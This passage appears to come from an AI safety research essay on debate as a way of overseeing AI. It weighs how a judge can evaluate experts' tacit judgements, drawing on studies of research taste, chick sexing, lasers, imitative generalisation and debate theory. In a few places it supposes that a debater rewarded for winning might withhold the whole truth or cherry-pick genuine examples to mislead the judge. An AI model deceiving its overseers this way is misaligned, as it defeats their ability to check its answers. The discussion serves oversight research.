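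| Main cause of the disagreement | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | pointing to the text |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | citing the work |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | a clearer text |
| It was unclear how closely a proposal should answer the question | 5% | a clearer instruction |
| They had different empirical expectations | 23% | an experiment or later events |
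| They weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | no fact about the proposal |
| Other | 19% | unclear |

Discussion should be able to remove the causes in the first four rows, which account for 37% of the disagreements, so debate is well suited to these cases. If Alice has misread a proposal, Bob can quote the sentence she missed and the judge can look it up. If she doesn't know that somebody has already run the experiment, he can name the paper. Before they talk, a disagreement like this may look like a clash of taste, but an expert who says only "I don't think this is worth doing" may have missed a paragraph.

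The 23% with different empirical expectations are much closer to the kink. The researchers differed, for example, over how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. More discussion can reveal exactly what each expects, but it may not change either one's mind. But somebody could settle these disagreements by running the experiment or waiting.

Researchers can also disagree because they weigh a project's qualities differently. In one recorded discussion, a researcher preferred a simple project that checked whether jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, leave detectable side effects. She considered it the natural first step, but her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a more original project. They understood and respected each other's reasons but barely changed their rankings. Even if both projects had gone exactly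 as each researcher predicted, the two could still have disagreed about which was the better choice.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals, so nobody knows whether the ones researchers preferred would have produced better research. Agreement alone cannot show this. Suppose that in every pair one proposal really is better. Wherever two researchers disagree, exactly one of them is right. Wherever they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. If they agree on a share *A* of the pairs, their average accuracy can therefore be anywhere in the range

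(1 − *A*)/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ (1 + *A*)/2.

If researchers agree 53% of the time, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 23.5% to 76.5%. If they agree 77% of the time, it could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. Low agreement therefore proves that the average researcher is often wrong, but researchers who usually agree may also be wrong.

If researchers make their mistakes independently, their accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree. Two people who are each right with probability *a* agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², so agreement rates of 53%, 68% and 77% would correspond to accuracies of 62%, 80% and about 87%. But people in the same field read the same papers and learn from the same supervisors, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists who agreed about the aether, for example, were not making independent errors. The researchers in the TASTE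 study all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

In the invented debate, the odds were 1.5 to 1 in favour of "keep" after Bob's first three steps, so an expert's honest "drop" should change the judge's answer only if its likelihood ratio exceeds 1.5. If the expert is right with probability *a* about both harmful and harmless kinks, that ratio is *a*/(1 − *a*), and *a* must be above 60%. The judge should therefore still choose "keep" when a specialist who is right 55% of the time says "drop", even though the specialist knows more about kinks than the judge does. The expert has to be more accurate when their answer is less plausible to begin with. If the judge starts out 90% confident in the opposite answer, the expert has to be right more than 90% of the time.

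### Predictions that somebody later checked

Measuring the accuracy of research intuition requires known results to check predictions against. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same published paper, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They gave 45 pairs from language-processing research to 25 specialists, with five specialists for each of five topics, and asked which method in each pair had done better on more of the benchmarks. The specialists read a detailed description of both methods, without results, and spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

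The majority view of the five specialists was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Choosing the most accurate specialist for each topic in hindsight raises the figure to only 60.0%. A model that Wen and colleagues trained on earlier results scored 64.4% on the same pairs, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports further success with that approach.

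Individual specialists voted with the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more often than the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins. The coin figure is above 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The specialists' agreement is therefore weak evidence that they shared a mistaken view. They did share at least one weakness, because in pairs where the more mathematically complex method had lost, they often found it plausible and chose it anyway.

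With so few pairs, the specialists' true accuracy could be between about 34% and 64%, so the study does not rule out some skill. It also used only methods that appeared in published comparisons, and an experienced researcher may be good at rejecting ideas that are never published. The specialists were also forecasting from a written description, whereas Bob has the loss curves of three runs. The study does show that expertise in a topic does not guarantee meeting the 60% threshold.

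In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 research ideas to researchers, who spent about 100 hours on each and wrote a short paper. Some of the ideas came from people and others from a language model, and expert reviewers had scored them in an earlier study. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

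| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| People's ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Model's ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| People's ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before anyone had carried out the ideas, reviewers clearly preferred the model's to the people's. Afterwards that preference disappeared, and the people's ideas scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The early reviewers had often assumed that a method would work and scored the idea on that basis. One admitted that the result was "pretty hard to predict". The later reviewers could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that nobody had mentioned before.

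Scores given to an idea before and after it was carried out were almost unrelated, with correlations from −0.32 to 0.21 depending on the criterion and on who had the idea. Each group had about 20 ideas, so only a correlation larger than roughly 0.4 would have stood out from chance, and scores from small groups of reviewers are noisy. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest ability to predict which ideas would work. The later scores are also opinions, though reviewers had results to base them on by then. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, where it may be unusually hard to guess what will work.

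Results from the natural sciences are a little more encouraging. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Other specialists answered them correctly about 20% of the time. They also rated how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable, and about 80% of the time on those they considered highly predictable. Language models did about as well overall, at 14% to 26%, but their accuracy was about 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome.

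This may not conflict with Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, because the rating was more about the experiment than about the expert's own feeling. Kahneman and Klein themselves recommend asking whether the situation is one in which anybody could know. If experts were right on 80% of the predictable cases and on 20% of all questions, the predictable cases made up at most a quarter of the total. So an honest specialist may be able to tell a judge which intuitions to trust, but will usually have to admit that the one in question isn't among them, which a debater rewarded for winning has no reason to do.

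### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Nobody expects an experiment to show whether a moral theory is correct, and parts of AI safety research depend on similar questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that experts may still agree about whether a particular argument is good. They collected short texts defending a position in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety or politics, together with 951 critiques of those texts. Experts rated each critique for how central the point it attacked was, how successfully it attacked that point, and whether it was correct and clear. The collection has since grown to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

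One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored it at or near zero, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique objects that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. The same experts gave it full marks or close to it. They could explain the difference in a sentence, but Claude Opus 4, judging the first critique without that insight, scored it 0.9 out of 1.

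To test how far such ratings depend on the rater, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in discussion and were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On a combined measure from 0 to 1, individual ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. Raters who held opposite views about a conclusion largely agreed on how strong a critique of it was.

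Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters found each other's readings of the text implausible. In another, they disagreed about whether the original text had already accounted for the critique's point. The third was over an intuition pump, an example designed to make the reader feel that something must be so, and only some raters found it compelling. Cooper and colleagues observe that how compelling people find such an example is often closely connected with the conclusion they already accept.

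Agreement is much higher than in the TASTE study, but the two figures are not comparable. Baig and colleagues checked each judgement against people who had not been present, while Cooper and colleagues measured agreement among people who had just spent hours talking to one another. Several of the raters also belonged to the team that built the dataset, and the team accepts that others might have agreed less. Still, the result is consistent with the breakdown of disagreements about proposals. Discussion can resolve misreadings and missed objections, but it can do little when an argument depends on whether an example feels right.

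### Aesthetic fit

Some tacit judgements are about what fits, such as whether a line belongs in a poem, which of two correct proofs is more natural, or whether a theory is too contrived to be true. The classic discussion is *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), in which the philosopher David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

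Until then, the people laughing were in much the same position as the judge of a debate. They could not taste leather or iron, and the two supposed experts disagreed. Yet both men were right, and each had noticed what the other had missed. So experts can disagree without imagining things, at least when they are describing different aspects of the same object.

Hume adds that if nobody had emptied the cask, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as fine but much harder to prove. Most works of art have no equivalent of the key that proved the kinsmen right, so Hume proposes relying on the joint verdict of good critics, people with sound sense and delicate perception who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice. He argues that whether somebody has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can dispute and investigate like any other, so good critics are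 not simply defined as the people who like good art. He also accepts that some differences will remain among good critics. For example, a man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age.

Frank Sibley argues in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that taste does not follow rules. If he is right, a debater has no rule of taste to give the judge to apply. Whether a vase is graceful depends on its shape and colour, but no description of them, however full, logically guarantees that it is graceful. The slender lines and pale tints that make one vase delicate may make another insipid. Some descriptions do rule out an aesthetic quality. For example, a painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. A debater could therefore sometimes refute an aesthetic claim with a fact the judge can check, but could never prove one that way.

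Sibley points out that critics support their judgements by drawing attention to a particular line or colour, offering a comparison, or saying the same thing again in other words until the listener sees the quality they are describing. This works only if the listener can see it, so the judge in a debate about aesthetic fit would need to have some taste already or acquire it during the debate.

Mathematicians may be wrong about what they are responding to when they call a proof beautiful, even though they share a long training and often talk about beautiful proofs. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Ratings of beauty were almost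 unrelated to ratings of simplicity, although many writers on mathematical beauty treat the two as closely linked.

Each mathematician in that study described a different proof, but for *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), Inglis and Aberdein had a group of mathematicians assess the same proof. They found widespread disagreement on all four dimensions, including precision. A single proof is limited evidence, and mathematicians might agree more about which of two proofs is more elegant than about how elegant one proof is. Still, the result casts some doubt on Jacob Pfau's proposed experiment with textbook proofs, because mathematicians may not share a sense of naturalness that a debater could appeal to.

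In physics, the dispute is about whether beauty is evidence of truth. Paul Dirac said that beautiful equations matter more than agreement with experiment, because a discrepancy may come from a detail that later work will correct. His equation for the electron led to the prediction of antimatter. Steven Weinberg compared the physicist to a horse trainer who calls a racehorse beautiful, having learned from long experience what kind of horse wins races. On this view, a sense of beauty is the kind of skilled intuition that Kahneman and Klein describe.

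James McAllister's *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996) explains how such a sense might develop. Scientists come to value the aesthetic features of theories according to how successful those theories have been, a process McAllister calls the aesthetic induction. Taste therefore follows success after a delay. Astronomers who had learned to admire circular motion found Kepler's ellipses ugly, and physicists who were used to theories they could picture disliked quantum mechanics. Taste would then be a fair guide in settled periods but a poor one when a field most needs to change. If some aesthetic feature did go with truth, scientists could eventually discover it through this process, but McAllister does not think they have clearly done so yet.

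In *Lost in Math* (2018), Sabine Hossenfelder argues that ideals of beauty have led fundamental physics astray. Her main example is naturalness, the expectation that a good theory should not need very precise and unexplained cancellations between large numbers. The mass of the Higgs boson seems to need them, so many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find further particles that would make the cancellations unnecessary. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has not found those particles. Defenders of naturalness can point to the charm quark. Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated its mass before it was discovered in 1974, using reasoning that physicists now often describe as a naturalness argument.

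Weinberg's comparison is weakest on feedback, because a trainer sees hundreds of races but a physicist may see only one or two fundamental theories confirmed in a lifetime. Textbooks also highlight beautiful theories that turned out to be true, while few physicists learn much about beautiful theories that turned out to be wrong, such as Kepler's scheme of planetary orbits nested in the five regular solids or the nineteenth-century theory that atoms are knotted vortices. And if McAllister is right that successful theories come to look beautiful partly because they succeeded, looking back at them exaggerates how well beauty predicted success.

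### Three standards for a tacit judgement

Some tacit judgements are right or wrong depending on a later outcome, whatever colleagues think of them. Examples are the judgement about the kink, the empirical expectations behind 23% of the disagreements about proposals and, despite its aesthetic vocabulary, "This theory is too ugly to be true". A laboratory that recorded enough of these predictions could find out how often they are right. In practice, the outcome may arrive too late or be too expensive to obtain, or the laboratory may prevent it by acting on the judgement.

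Other judgements can be checked only against the agreement of trained people. If people with the relevant training, judging separately, agree that a vase is graceful or a proof is clear, no separate fact could show them all to be wrong. Their agreement is most of what makes the answer right, so it is important that they judge separately. Agreement among students of one teacher may only reflect a house style, and agreement among people who have just talked to each other may partly reflect politeness. Inglis and Aberdein's second study also shows that we cannot take agreement for granted, so someone has to measure it for the kind of judgement in question.

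Other judgements are matters of preference. The two researchers who ranked the jailbreak projects differently no longer disagreed about any facts, and neither do readers who differ over whether they prefer Ovid or Tacitus. An expert can explain what each choice involves but has no special authority over which to make. If a debate on such a question has to name a winner, the verdict will reflect the judge's values or the designer's chosen default, and training on it would teach the system to treat a preference as a fact.

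The same remark can belong to any of these groups. A researcher who calls a proposal "not very exciting" may be predicting that it will fail, reporting that it falls short of what the field regards as a good question, or expressing a stronger liking for novelty than most people have. A debater can find out which by asking what would show the researcher to be wrong. Bob has an answer, because testing the full-sized model would show whether the gain survives.

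## Giving the judge the expert's skill

If the judge could learn to read loss curves, the judge could check the kink. The judge would not have to become as good as Bob, because being right more than 60% of the time would be enough to reverse the verdict.

### A rule for sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching to avoid spending money on feeding birds that will never lay. Professional sexers look at a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent for about half a second. They sort about 1,000 birds an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. They say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide (Horsey, 2002, *The art of chicken sexing*).

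Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, turned much of this skill into a short rule. For almost twenty years, Biederman had occasionally looked at a published set of 18 pictures without seeing what distinguished the sexes. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was rounded in males and pointed or flat in females. Carlson agreed with their sketch of the difference.

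To test the rule, they asked 36 students and academics with no experience to classify the 18 pictures. Half of these novices then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet, and their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The other half tried again without the sheet and went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between their scores and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests the rule captured much of what the professionals were seeing.

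Reading for a minute had not made the novices better than the professionals at sexing live birds. The pictures showed unusually difficult types, and a professional with a live bird can press on the bump and watch its shape change. The sexers estimated that they had needed about ten weeks to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best, mostly because they had to learn the rare types.

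A rule as accurate as this one would be more than enough for judging the kink. If it were right 84% of the time about both harmful and harmless kinks, its likelihood ratio would be 0.84/0.16 = 5.25. A judge who applied it and concluded that the kink was harmful would lower their estimate of the chance that "keep" is right from 60% to about 22%.

Two outsiders, Biederman and Shiffrar, worked out Carlson's rule by asking him where he looked. A laboratory could try the same with Bob by asking him to circle whatever bothers him in forty loss curves, then looking for what the circles have in common. But Biederman and Shiffrar already knew the sex of every chick in the pictures, and without that knowledge they could not have told Carlson's rule from its opposite. This matters in a debate because Alice will offer the judge a rule of her own.

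### Lasers that nobody could build from the literature

Written rules have worked less well in experimental physics. Collins (*The TEA Set*, 1974) studied the spread of a new high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning another that had a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked there. Even then, the first attempt often failed and they had to ask again.

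Secrecy explains part of this. The laboratories were competing, and their scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing more. One told Collins that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A debater could do the same with the judge, although the opponent would then have a reason to supply what was missing.

Openness would not have been enough, because the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised, only because of his previous experience, that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which everyone had considered unimportant. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. Two other groups got their lasers to work without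 that precision, one by shaping the electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

An honest expert might therefore give the judge a rule that omits something essential and insists on something irrelevant. The chicks could be told apart mostly by the shape of one bump. But the laser depended on many parts acting together, and one of its developers had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked. It is hard to know in advance whether a kink in a loss curve is more like the case of the chicks or that of the laser.

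The study does not show that written instructions can never be enough. Collins allowed that somebody might succeed with them, and he reported that the early articles were meant mainly to establish who had been first. (He later recalled, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, that the journals contained very good information and people who relied on it still failed.) A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group trying to follow it began by telephoning the authors. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), which studies a different problem, the measurement of a property of sapphire, suggests that a small addition to experimental reports could make results easier to reproduce.

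A physicist who misunderstood the instructions found out when the laser did not work, but a judge who misunderstands Bob's rule will apply it to the kink and reach a verdict without noticing the mistake.

### When giving reasons makes a judgement worse

Putting a judgement into words may also damage it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about their choice of university subject. The ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who had. A second study, in which 243 students chose between college courses, gave a similar result. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons can lead people to notice criteria that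 are not the best ones and base their choices on them.

The famous jam study is weaker than its reputation. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which presents the views of the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, points out that most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons. They may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes and fallen back on whatever was easy to describe. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but five students are too few to prove much.

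Newell and Shanks are more critical of a related claim, that people make better complex choices if something distracts them from thinking. In an early experiment, 60% of distracted people chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction. This is a reason for caution about small experiments in this area, but it does not refute the jam study, because being distracted is different from not giving reasons. The effect of giving reasons seems possible but not established. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also accept that an opinion changed after reflection might be better informed than the original.

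If the effect is real, the judge is more at risk from it than Bob is. The students were novices who, unlike professional tasters, had no vocabulary for jam. A judge who has just begun to develop a feel for loss curves might lose that feel after reading a fluent list of reasons why this kink is harmless. As a simple precaution, the judge could write down a reading of the curve before the debate starts.

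### Teaching by example

The chick sexers had learned their skill without a rule. None of those Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They learned by sorting live birds while experts checked the results. Bob could teach the judge in a similar way, using archived loss curves that have kinks, each labelled to show whether the gain survived at full size. The judge would then predict the outcomes of more curves without seeing the labels. The score would show whether the judge had learned the skill well enough to rely on it.

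A great deal depends on who picks the examples. Imagine an archive of 200 runs with kinks, in which the depth of the kink has nothing to do with the outcome:

| | Gain vanished | Gain survived |
|---|---|---|
| Deep kink | 50 | 50 |
| Shallow kink | 50 | 50 |

Bob shows the judge ten runs with deep kinks whose gains vanished and ten with shallow kinks whose gains survived. Every record is genuine, and the judge concludes that deep kinks are harmful. A random sample of twenty would fit Bob's claim this perfectly by chance with probability (½)²⁰, about one in a million, so a judge who forgets that Bob chose the runs will feel almost certain. Alice can answer with ten deep kinks that did no harm and ten shallow ones that did, which leaves the judge with forty genuine examples but no idea whether depth matters.

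Letting both debaters choose the examples would work for a rule with no exceptions. If every deep kink were harmful, Alice could not find a counterexample, and her failure would be evidence for the rule. But a rule based on experience is more likely to hold, say, 80% of the time, which leaves Alice plenty of exceptions to show. To learn how common the exceptions are, the judge needs a random sample of examples or the whole archive.

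The archive may be unrepresentative. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, describes a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky is on snow. A learner could conclude that "husky" means a picture with a lot of white in its lower half, and would make no mistakes until a husky appeared on grass. Similarly, if all the harmful kinks in a laboratory's archive came from runs on one data set, the judge might learn to recognise the data set. The worst-looking kinks may also have no recorded outcome, because distrusted methods seldom reach full size.

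A biased choice of examples can also make a good expert look bad. The professional sexers scored 72% on pictures that over-represented rare types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how often its type occurs, the figure rose to 84%, which accounts for about half of the gap between the sexers' accuracy in the experiment and at work. Alice could similarly discredit Bob as a teacher by testing him on the strangest kinks in the archive.

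Even if the examples are fair, there may be too few for the judge to learn the skill. A professional chick sexer handles about a million birds a year, far more than the full-sized training runs any laboratory could show a judge.

### Guidance learned from data

In an interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes gave an example of why debate handles knowledge from experience badly. She imagined two debaters with a physics problem. One says that analysing such problems in terms of energy usually works better than in terms of forces, but its only argument is that it has tried many problems. The other claims the opposite experience. They could repeatedly halve the record of past problems until they reached one they disagreed about, but going back over all the data whenever such a claim came up would be impractical.

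Imitative generalisation avoids this by going through the data once and extracting guidance that people can read and use. It is Barnes's simplified version of Paul Christiano's "learning the prior" proposal. Below, *z* stands for a candidate text of guidance, *x* for a case and *y* for its correct answer.

1. People judge how plausible *z* is before seeing how well it fits the data. This gives a prior probability, *P*(*z*).
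2. People take *z* as true and say how likely each answer is in cases whose answers are already known. This gives *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).
3. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, because the search will go through far more texts than people could read.
4. The search looks for the text with the highest value of log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*), where the sum covers all the known cases.
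5. People use the winning text to answer new cases, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

In the dog example, "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a lot of white in the lower half" fit the labelled photographs equally well. People find the first a far more plausible description of a breed, so it wins, and someone who follows it will recognise a husky on grass. The models only imitate people on the kinds of case they have trained on, and a person using the guidance generalises from those cases to new ones.

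For the kink, *x* would be a loss curve and *y* whether the gain survived. Suppose that readers of one page of guidance give an 80% probability to one outcome for each of 100 archived runs, and that this outcome is the right one in 80 of them. Readers with no guidance say 50% every time. The guidance makes the record more probable by a factor of

(0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰) / 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 230 million.

The rule would therefore win even if people had at first thought it a million times less plausible than having no rule. In a debate about one kink, a true but implausible answer has no comparable way to overcome the judge's doubts.

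A small archive gives much less protection. With eight right out of ten, the factor is only about 7. A rule no better than a coin toss has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, so a search through 1,000 such rules would turn up about 55 that did this well. The judge would then have only people's sense of what is plausible to rule them out.

Guidance found in this way has an advantage over an explanation from Bob, who may have reached his opinion in one way and defended it in another. The guidance is scored only on how well people predict with it, so a story that sounds good but doesn't help them predict will lose. Once the guidance exists, a debate could end at the claim that this kind of kink is harmful according to the guidance, and the judge could look up the passage. If the guidance were too long to read, the debaters could point to the relevant parts and argue about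 what they imply.

Barnes describes the scheme as closer to a research proposal than an algorithm. One difficulty is the search, because training can adjust a neural network's weights gradually using calculus to find the direction of improvement, but there is no equivalent for a long text. Language models have since made some of this easier. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents ExperiGen, a system that finds hypotheses in unstructured data and tests them statistically. The hypotheses in this type of work are statements like "shorter tweets receive more likes", which fit in a sentence and can be applied by anybody.

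Much of what an expert or a network has learned may not fit in a sentence or even a book. Barnes observes that explaining in words how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing someone examples. Written instructions for a blind person would have to begin with calculations on individual pixels. In the interview with Filan, she said that writing out everything learned by AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, would be horribly inefficient, and that the reader would have no idea what was going on.

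When readable guidance predicts badly, the search may select a text consisting only of "copy the output of this neural network". That text can fit every known case, but people can't tell from it whether the network will be right about new ones. They are supposed to rate such a text as implausible, but it could still win if nothing readable came close to its accuracy. "Trust Bob about kinks" is the same type of guidance, and a judge who followed it would learn nothing about loss curves.

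Barnes also considers guidance in the form of a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A person reading the notes could reject a "husky detector" that responded to snow and ignored ears and tail. It is unclear whether notes could ever convey everything a network has learned. In a network trained on loss curves, the most useful part might respond to a pattern that no researcher has a word for.

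### A model trained on citations

The judge can be a model, which can learn from far more examples than a person could study. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair were matched by field and date, but one had received significantly more citations than the other. They trained language models to read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reason about them and pick the one with more citations, rewarding correct answers. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

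| Test for the larger Qwen3 model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, the much more general GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. A version of the trained model that learned only from computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%. The gains held when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so the model had not just learned to recognise famous authors.

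These results are strong, but the signal is popularity. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected total citations, and good judgement as picking the paper with more. The model reads the authors' account of their findings but never sees the data. Good work does attract citations, and the transfer to reviewers' scores suggests that the model has learned something about what specialists respect. But it predicted online attention about as well, which is what we would expect if it had learned what catches the eye. No test checked whether a paper's claims were true. A more informative test would use pairs in which the more cited result later failed to replicate and the less cited one held up. If the model still preferred the more cited paper, that would show it had learned popularity.

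Tong and colleagues used a smaller judge model to train other models to propose research ideas. A panel of three language models preferred the larger trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. Nobody carried out these ideas, and in Si and colleagues' study, reviewers' preference for a model's ideas disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas. Debaters trained with a citation-trained judge might likewise learn to describe their answers the way highly cited papers describe theirs. A correct but unfashionable answer would again be at a disadvantage, because of the field's preferences rather than a layperson's.

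For the kink, a laboratory could train a model on outcomes instead of citations, to predict which gains survive at full size. The training target would then be the truth, but there would be far less data. The accuracy of Tong and colleagues' models rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, and a laboratory may have only a few hundred outcomes. If the model did learn to read kinks, its skill would be in its weights, so the person responsible for the debate still could not read the kink and would have to decide how far to trust the model.

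## Letting experts decide the last step

A laboratory may employ someone who can read loss curves even if the judge cannot. The judge could hear the debate as before and pass only the last question, whether the kink is harmful, to that specialist. Good specialists have little time, so this is practical only if a debate needs very few answers from them.

### One question from a long argument

In debate theory, the expert would serve as the human-judgement oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has the debaters use this oracle by predicting what people would answer, based on what they learned about people in training, while the judge uses it by asking actual people.

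Complexity theorists already knew how one powerful, untrusted prover could convince a weak checker of the result of a huge computation. But those proofs need a precise mathematical definition of the computation, and they fail if the computation consults a black box. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, because it has no source code for the checker to analyse. Adding an opponent who gains by exposing the prover's mistakes avoids this problem.

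Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long contract. One misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read the whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. Alice writes out her whole case for the contract, including the answer she expects a person to give at each step. Bob reads all of it and points to one step. The judge asks a person about that step, and Alice loses if the person's answer differs from hers. The number of questions people must answer does not depend on the length of the contract. The guarantee holds only if people could have checked the entire argument themselves, given enough time.

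People often give different answers to the same question, so in another version Alice predicts the probability that a person would agree with her. Suppose she is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She predicts that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

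The sample may have to be very large, depending on how far a small shift in people's answers can move the conclusion. Even if the conclusion moves no further than the answers do, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question to check Alice's estimate to within one part in 600. A laboratory would accept a much rougher estimate. The theorem guarantees only that the number of answers does not grow with the length of the argument.

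*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits, or yes-or-no entries, the judge has to read. For example, in a computation of a million simple logical operations, Alice writes down the result of each one. Bob names an operation he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. In general, log₂(*size*) + 3 bits are enough, where *size* is the number of operations. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on every part of the input, no protocol can do much better.

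Counting queries doesn't account for how hard each one is. Checking a logical operation and deciding whether a kink in a loss curve is harmful could both count as one query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the total. Still, if a debate needs only one difficult answer, a laboratory can put the effort into getting a good one. A specialist would need a week to review the whole case for the training method, but might study three loss curves in an hour.

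### When people are wrong in the same way

Because the theory treats the oracle's answers as correct, Alice wins in the caffeine example by predicting what the raters will say. If three quarters of them see a flaw that isn't there, she is right to predict that, and the study is left out. "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" (2023) ends by acknowledging that human judgement is fallible, and leaves open whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong about some questions.

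One response is to accept only arguments whose conclusions would hold despite a few wrong answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) assume that the conclusion would stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers changed. A checker can then question a single prover, without an opponent, and spot-check a number of answers roughly proportional to 1/ε. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making arguments robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would correct occasional slips but not a mistake that almost everyone makes.

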